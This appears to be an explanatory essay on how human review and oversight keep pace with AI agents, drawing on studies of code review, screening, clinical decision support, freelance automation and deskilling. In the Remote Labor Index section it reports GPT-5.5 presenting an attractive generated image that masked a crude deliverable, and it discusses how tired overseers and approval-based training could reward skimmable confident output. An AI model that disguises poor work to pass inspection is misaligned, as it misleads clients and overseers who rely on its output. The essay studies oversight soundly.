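The person who delegates a task is often not the one who checks it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

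By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues whose use had not changed. Their main estimate, which controls for company-wide changes in each month, is an increase of about 1.5 times. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so eager users may also have been productive for other reasons.

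After developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. Agents may work less well on old code or need more explanation of it. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of age.

Review load is the human time needed to check what agents produce. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. To read everything as carefully as before, reviewers would have had to spend more than twice as long.

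The company responded by having people review a smaller share of the work. The table gives the approximate percentage of pull requests that received each kind of review at the start and end of the study.

| Kind of review | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 50 |
| Automated review by AI | 19 | 84 |

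The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled, so nearly all of the extra reviews left no record of what the reviewer had examined. These figures don't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

Thorough review also became slower. At first, 90% of the changes that received written comments from a person were merged within about 63 hours of the first saved work. That time rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

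Shortening checks can lose more time than it saves. Suppose the bookkeeper halves her check of each account to 5 minutes and now catches 50% of failures instead of 80%. For familiar accounts where errors are minor, the average time per account, including time lost to errors, falls slightly from 20.4 minutes to 19. Where errors are serious, it rises from 47.4 minutes to 86.5, which is more than doing the account by hand would take.

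The same pressure seems to affect some contributors to open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%, but they already received less review in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, when their rate was about 50%.

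*On Autopilot?* (2026) also studied open-source pull requests and found that most of those written jointly by a person and an AI system were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite, because newcomers are less likely to know the project's unwritten rules.

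### Code that does not reach users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond writing code to publishing software. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone.

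Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits, which are small saved changes to the code. They worked on 50% more projects but produced only 30% more releases, or published versions of a program.

The researchers explain this with the economic idea of a weak link. People still have to review the changes, combine them and prepare a release, and they have not become much faster at it. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. The researchers estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which is low. For one stage with equal weights, that gives:

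output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code from the previous stage and H is the human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If A rises to 2.8 and H doubles, output rises by 127%. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model links several stages, but the example shows why an organisation may gain more from extra review capacity than from a faster agent.

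The drop from 180% to 30% may not be due to review alone, since someone also has to decide what to build. Releases may also contain more changes than they used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them. Their data also do not cover software that companies build for internal use.

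### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Anthropic's employees use agents unusually heavily, so their experience may show what other companies will face later. In October 2026, the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, which draws on usage records, employment data, staff surveys and 17 interviews. Claude spent about 80% of the time in employees' interactive sessions waiting for human input, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes this input as instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals.

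An idle agent costs very little, so many of these agents were probably waiting while their user dealt with another agent, sat in a meeting or slept. The figure therefore doesn't show that people spent most of the session reviewing. But a faster agent would shorten only the part of the session when it is working. In a one-hour session where the agent works for 12 minutes, doubling its speed would save only 6 minutes.

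Employees also get far more output from Claude than they can read. The Anthropic Institute estimated that reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions would take 424 hours a week in engineering and research, 43 in finance and accounting, and 35 in sales. These appear to be per-employee figures, although Financial Express does not say so explicitly. If so, no engineer could read it all, since a week has 168 hours. In NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, one engineer describes facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

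Some employees responded by building systems to coordinate and monitor their agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on this work rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The cost model leaves this work out because it isn't part of briefing or checking any single task. If the bookkeeper spent ten hours in a month maintaining the agent's instructions and alerts, and the agent reconciled 100 accounts that month, she would have to add six minutes to the time counted for each account.

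Between December 2025 and May 2026, commits per engineer also grew about 5.1 times, and invoices processed per accounts payable employee grew 1.4 times. The report compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. AI-written and human-written code did not differ significantly on quality measures such as later deletions and reversed changes.

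The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the report acknowledges that the employees who chose to adopt agents may already have been more productive or had larger projects. Anthropic was also growing very quickly, and it sells the product its staff were using. The report found that junior hiring fell as a share of technical recruitment, which raises a separate question about how people will learn to check agents' work.

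### Can tests and automated review relieve the bottleneck?

He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. The waiting agents at Anthropic fit that conclusion. But the company in their study also provides good evidence that software can do much of the checking.

As its AI reviewers took on more of the work, that company still merged most changes, even though there were many more of them. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes than usual, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. If the AI reviewers were missing many serious errors that people used to catch, one might expect more reversals and repairs.

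This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't establish that AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. The researchers point out that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is harder to maintain. Staff may also have labelled mainly the safer changes as AI-written. In the cost model, the study shows that c fell for many changes, but d and L remain unknown.

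Tests are a stronger automated check than a second AI system's opinion, because they run the program and show what happens. Failed tests probably explain why agents recovered from their mistakes in so many of the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. But a test covers only what its author thought to check, so the agent that built an endlessly scrolling page could have passed every test it wrote.

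We can use the cost model to estimate where automated review would help. Suppose an automated check takes one minute of the bookkeeper's time and catches 60% of failures, while her own ten-minute check catches 80%. The table shows the expected time, in minutes, for delegating a familiar account.

| Check | Missed error costs 300 minutes | Missed error costs 3,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper only | 20.4 | 47.4 |
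| Automated only | 13.8 | 67.8 |
| Both, with independent misses | 20.0 | 30.8 |
| Both, but the automated check catches nothing she would miss | 21.4 | 48.4 |

When errors do little harm, the automated check alone is best and frees the bookkeeper for other work. When errors do serious harm, relying on it alone is worse than having her spend 60 minutes doing the account by hand. Adding it to her own check helps a great deal if it catches failures she would miss, but otherwise it only adds a minute. This is another reason to have the automated reviewer use the bank statements.

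He, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code nobody reads. The decision should depend on how much harm a missed error would do and how familiar the work is, rather than on whether a reviewer has time.

This approach suits software because tests take little effort to run and bad changes are usually easy to reverse. Demirer and colleagues caution that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so their estimates may not apply to other kinds of work.

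## What have deployments outside software shown?

Software accounts for nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic measured, and much of the best evidence from other fields concerns AI systems that are not agents. It is still useful because hospitals and companies using these systems also have to decide which cases a person sees and how to handle unusual ones. In Swedish breast screening, AI has determined how many radiologists examine each X-ray. In a chain of Kenyan clinics, AI reviews clinicians' notes and interrupts the clinicians when they seem to have made a mistake. Customer service departments give AI the routine questions, and researchers have tested agents on entire freelance projects.

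### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray) in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the mammograms that only one radiologist needs to read. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

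The software estimates how likely each mammogram is to show cancer. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied a similar system, which gives scores from 1 to 10, in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* In MASAI, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists also saw the software's assessment to help them decide. At least one radiologist read every examination, so a person still looked at every cancer the software had underrated.

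The system in this trial is a fixed image classifier that scores pictures and takes no actions, so the trial is evidence about sorting cases by risk, not about agents that use tools.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the arrangement cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, yet they found more cancers. Giving every woman one reading instead of two would have cut the workload by 50%, so most women must have had only one.

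*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the latest results. It compares the two groups on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last scheduled one. The table combines the paper's main findings, as reported by HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and epocrates, with the earlier detection figures.

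| Measure | With the software | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that it caught:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

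The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the software, or about 82 cases instead of 93, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by saying that the software reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

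The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists using the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European position paper gives an optimistic interpretation because most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help show how many of the additional cancers would have been found then anyway.

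### A warning light for clinicians

Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi use AI to check clinicians' work. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's first tool reviewed a patient's record when the clinician clicked a button, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025).

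The new version, AI Consult, runs in the background. When a clinician moves on from a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews what has been entered and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow displays a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

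Penda had to adjust the threshold for red alerts repeatedly. Early versions interrupted clinicians over real gaps in a patient's history that nobody at Penda would normally have time to fill. Clinicians who see many such alerts may start ignoring all of them.

In early 2025, Penda randomly assigned about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to use the tool. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. Independent doctors rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows the reduction in errors after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool, and how often the doctors found an error after each final colour. All figures are percentages.

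| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with the tool | Errors after red | Errors after yellow | Errors after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8 | 33.3 | 22.7 | 14.5 |
| Tests | 10.3 | 29.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0 | 46.2 | 35.3 | 20.5 |
| Treatment | 12.7 | 68.1 | 54.0 | 33.6 |

The reductions are worthwhile, but many errors remained. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevents about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that doctors made a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, as judged by the doctors who rated the visits. Even when the tool showed green, a third of the treatments contained an error. For tests, the colour did not usefully indicate whether the clinician had made a mistake. Some of these errors may have been differences of opinion, because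 two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance.

At first, clinicians often ignored the warnings. They left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the other group, where the software ran but displayed nothing. Penda then coached them, appointed experienced colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how they compared with others. The rate fell to about 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. A company that installs a warning system without similar follow-up might benefit much less.

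Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. This is more hopeful than the loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, which limits the potential for bias. But they saw only the written records, so a tool that prompted clinicians to write more could have raised the clinicians' scores without improving care as much.

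The evidence about patients' health is much weaker. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and this difference could be chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Even if the missing replies didn't skew the results, a study would need roughly 24,000 answers per group, about three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

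### Routine questions to AI, exceptions to people

Companies that use AI in customer service mostly publish their own figures, without a comparison group. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Klarna said in a February 2024 press release that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers could still ask for a person. Klarna reported that the assistant satisfied customers as well as its human staff did, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

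In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It changed how work was divided but kept the AI assistant, which it said later that year was doing the work of even more staff.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts more completely. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The staff union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles.

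Neither company published enough data to show which kinds of questions led to errors. But a bot can easily miss an exception in this arrangement, because an unusual question may still produce a fluent answer. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after a death in the family and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's policy did not allow that. Nobody at the airline corrected the answer before he bought the ticket, and he discovered the error only when the airline refused his claim. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

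AI can also suggest replies while a person answers every customer. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied this arrangement among 5,172 support workers in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). Workers with the suggestions resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. The suggestions helped most with moderately rare problems, which workers had seldom seen but which appeared often enough in the training data for the system to learn from them. So a case that is unusual for a person may be routine for the system, and leaving all rare cases to people alone could deprive them of useful help. For very rare problems, the system also has few examples to learn from.

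### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what happens when someone gives an agent an entire job. It collects 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including animated advertisements, floor plans, sound effects and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. It has to settle anything unclear by itself, because the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

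The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Many of the failures were in execution. The evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' deliveries, missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, and poor quality in 45.6%. One typical fault was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The premise that agents execute well therefore did not fit their work outside text and code.

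Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In the 10 November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

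Better models do not explain all of the increase since 2025. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. By July, the limit had risen to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results, but does not say by how much.

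Human evaluation took an average of 11.4 minutes per project in the first round, a small fraction of the hours a professional needs to do the work. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the work improves.

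Automating the check did not work well. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to judge the projects and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate matched that of human reviewers on older models' projects. It then accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people accepted 6.25%. People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the agent accepted. In one project, the brief called for a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 faked an attractive one with an image generator. The 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen, but a reviewer would have to open that file to find out.

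The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on the projects that had taken people longer, so a client could not use a project's size to decide whether to give it to an agent. The kind of work was a better guide. Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents do best at sound, images, reports, and finding and organising data. They do worst where many files have to be consistent with one another, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

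If a failed attempt does no other harm and the client recognises it, letting the agent try first is worthwhile when:

chance of success × price of a freelancer > cost of the attempt + cost of checking it

If Fable 5.2 spends the full $150 that its predecessor was allowed and succeeds 41.3% of the time, an attempt would save money only if a freelancer would charge more than about $363, even if checking the work were free. That is well above the median price in the index. The break-even price would be lower if attempts cost less or if the agent were sent only the kinds of work it does well.

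Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the Remote Labor Index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that agents could automate whole professions. Scores also depend heavily on whether partial success counts. When the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of projects and GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8%. The tasks were different, but Epoch's figure is also an average score against a checklist, which gives credit for partly finished work that a client may have little use for.

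OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that clients are not simply buying less freelance work. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, and the finding does not show how much work clients now give to agents instead of freelancers.

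### Who finds the exception, and what a miss costs

In all four kinds of work, someone other than the AI system had a chance to notice its mistakes, but those chances differed greatly.

| Work | Who could notice an unusual case | How a missed case comes to light | Likely cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | The software and at least one radiologist | As an interval cancer or at a later screening | Delayed treatment |
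| Primary care | The clinician, with a warning from the software | When the patient gets worse, if at all | Wrong or delayed treatment |
| Customer service | Mainly the customer | Through a complaint or a second call | Usually time or a small sum |
| Freelance projects | The client, at the end | When someone inspects or uses the work | A wasted attempt, or a faulty design |

The two medical arrangements kept a person on every case, which makes sense when a missed problem can harm someone's health. Screening still saved a great deal of labour because the old system used two people. Penda's tool reduced errors but, by design, saved no labour. Customer service and freelance projects can save more labour because no employee has to look at each case, but they depend on someone else to object to mistakes.

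Whether anyone objects depends on what they know and what they stand to lose. A customer who wants a refund will notice if it doesn't arrive, but a client may not discover a mistake in a floor plan until a builder uses it. The packaging supplier in the invoice example would probably notice an overpayment, but it has less reason to report one than a customer has to report a missing refund. The company would therefore be unwise to take its suppliers' silence as a sign that the agent had handled their accounts correctly.

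## Do people remain able to oversee?

The bookkeeper can correct the agent because she has paid the packaging supplier by hand every month for years. Once the agent does that work, she stops practising it, and her successor may never have done it. Researchers studied the same problem in factories and cockpits decades before AI agents existed.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known analysis, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), is about industrial plants and aircraft. It starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to replace them. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the rest to the operators, who usually end up watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

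Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also forget how the process behaves, because people most easily recall what they use often. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal.

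They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who responds to a sudden alarm has no time for that.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect those events, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has little basis for judging those decisions. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

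Her argument is even stronger for an agent that struggles with unfamiliar cases. If the agent failed at random on ordinary accounts, the bookkeeper would get regular practice with them. An agent that handles those accounts well leaves the bookkeeper only the odd ones, which she recognises by comparing them with the ordinary ones she remembers. Alarms are also less useful here than in a chemical plant, where a temperature outside its normal range can trigger one, because a credit note copied as a bill produces a record that looks normal.

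The comparison has limits, because Bainbridge was writing mainly about processes that people must control in real time. An office can often wait a day while someone works out what is wrong with an account. The greater danger in office work is that nobody will know enough to see the problem, rather than that people will have to take over in a hurry.

### Tiredness, automation bias and lost skill

People often treat three effects on oversight as one, although they need different remedies. Overseers tire during a session. They show automation bias, accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. They may also lose skills they no longer practise.

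| Effect | When it appears | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Over minutes or hours | Compare decisions early and late in a session |
| Automation bias | In any decision, even the first | Show people a wrong answer from the machine |
| Loss of skill | Over months or years | Have people do the work without the machine |

The testers in Anthropic's trial of permission requests probably showed both automation bias and tiredness, since they missed most dangerous commands from the start and even more later in a session. A break might have prevented some of the later misses, but not the early ones. The trial could not detect a loss of skill because nobody tested the same people months apart.

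In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe "cognitive surrender", an extreme form of automation bias in which people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both their intuition and their deliberate reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

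Participants accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. Many people get questions like the bat-and-ball question wrong without help, so the AI system did not necessarily mislead everyone who accepted a wrong answer. But checking an answer to that question takes only a little arithmetic, so lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason people accept wrong answers to such questions.

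According to Wharton Executive Education's summary (2026), the researchers believe AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Experiments with short puzzles can't support such a broad claim. The experiments also measured what people did when they could consult an AI system, so they don't show that anyone lost the ability to reason without one.

### Endoscopists in Poland

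To find out whether people lose skill, researchers have to study their work without AI after they have become used to it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) does this with doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Whether doctors used it depended on the date, so they still did many examinations without it.

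The researchers compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations each centre did with the software. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software, unaided | 795 | 28.4 |
| After the software, unaided | 648 | 22.4 |
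| After the software, with its help | 734 | 25.3 |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each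 inspection took.

The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Even with the software's help, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Both of the later rates would be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

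van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose that doctors may have shifted their attention. A doctor who relies on software to spot growths might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In their published reply, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

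### Different results in Norway and Japan

A larger study has since found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 mm across.

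| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. A modest loss is still possible, since the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

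Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection at a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. That study ran for three years, so doctors' improvement with experience could have hidden a decline.

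The evidence that endoscopists lose skill when they work with AI is weak. This is only partly reassuring for people who oversee agents, because an endoscopist with AI still handles the instrument, examines the bowel and decides what to remove. A bookkeeper who delegates a reconciliation may do none of it herself, so she could lose more skill than an endoscopist would.

### Developers who learn with AI

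People who use AI while learning a task may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial for Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports that 52 mostly junior software engineers learned Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Each did two coding tasks, with or without AI help, and then took a quiz.

The AI group scored 17% lower, which Anthropic equates to nearly two letter grades. Based on details in the blog Engineer's Codex, if scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen engineer who had worked by hand would outscore one who had used AI about 70% of the time. The AI group took a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults), a skill people need when they check an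 agent's code.

How engineers used AI seemed to affect their quiz scores. According to InfoQ, those who asked it conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted. The result doesn't help Anthropic sell its coding tools, so commercial bias is less of a worry.

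*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. People who struggled with the puzzles may have been more likely to ask, which could explain part of the difference.

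### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that current agents fail to support effective oversight and also weaken the abilities people need to oversee them.

Users have to approve actions, check facts and anticipate harm while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Users cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They lose track of the work and get less practice doing it, which makes them worse at overseeing the next job.

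Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train models on signals such as whether users approve the models' work. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the training rewards the model for producing more of them. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the loop remains a hypothesis.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for both developers and organisations. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask them at important moments what assumption their approval rests on. They could also group related actions into a single review and use software to check anything that needs no judgement. Organisations could schedule breaks, share long oversight jobs among several people, have staff regularly do the work unaided, and choose reviewers who know the subject and gain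 nothing from approving the output. Software could monitor whether reviewers speed up as the work gets harder, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because overseeing an agent involves authorising actions and following a plan while the agent carries it out, not just evaluating a page. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their concern is reasonable, but much of their evidence on lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from people's own reports. They don't test the remedies they propose. The studies from Norway and Japan don't support a general claim that using AI makes people worse at working without it.

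### Leaving the routine approvals to software

Another response is to leave routine approvals to automated checks, roughly as Anthropic's auto mode does, and ask people only about decisions that need judgement. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without permission, but they doubt that better tools alone can keep people capable of making the remaining decisions.

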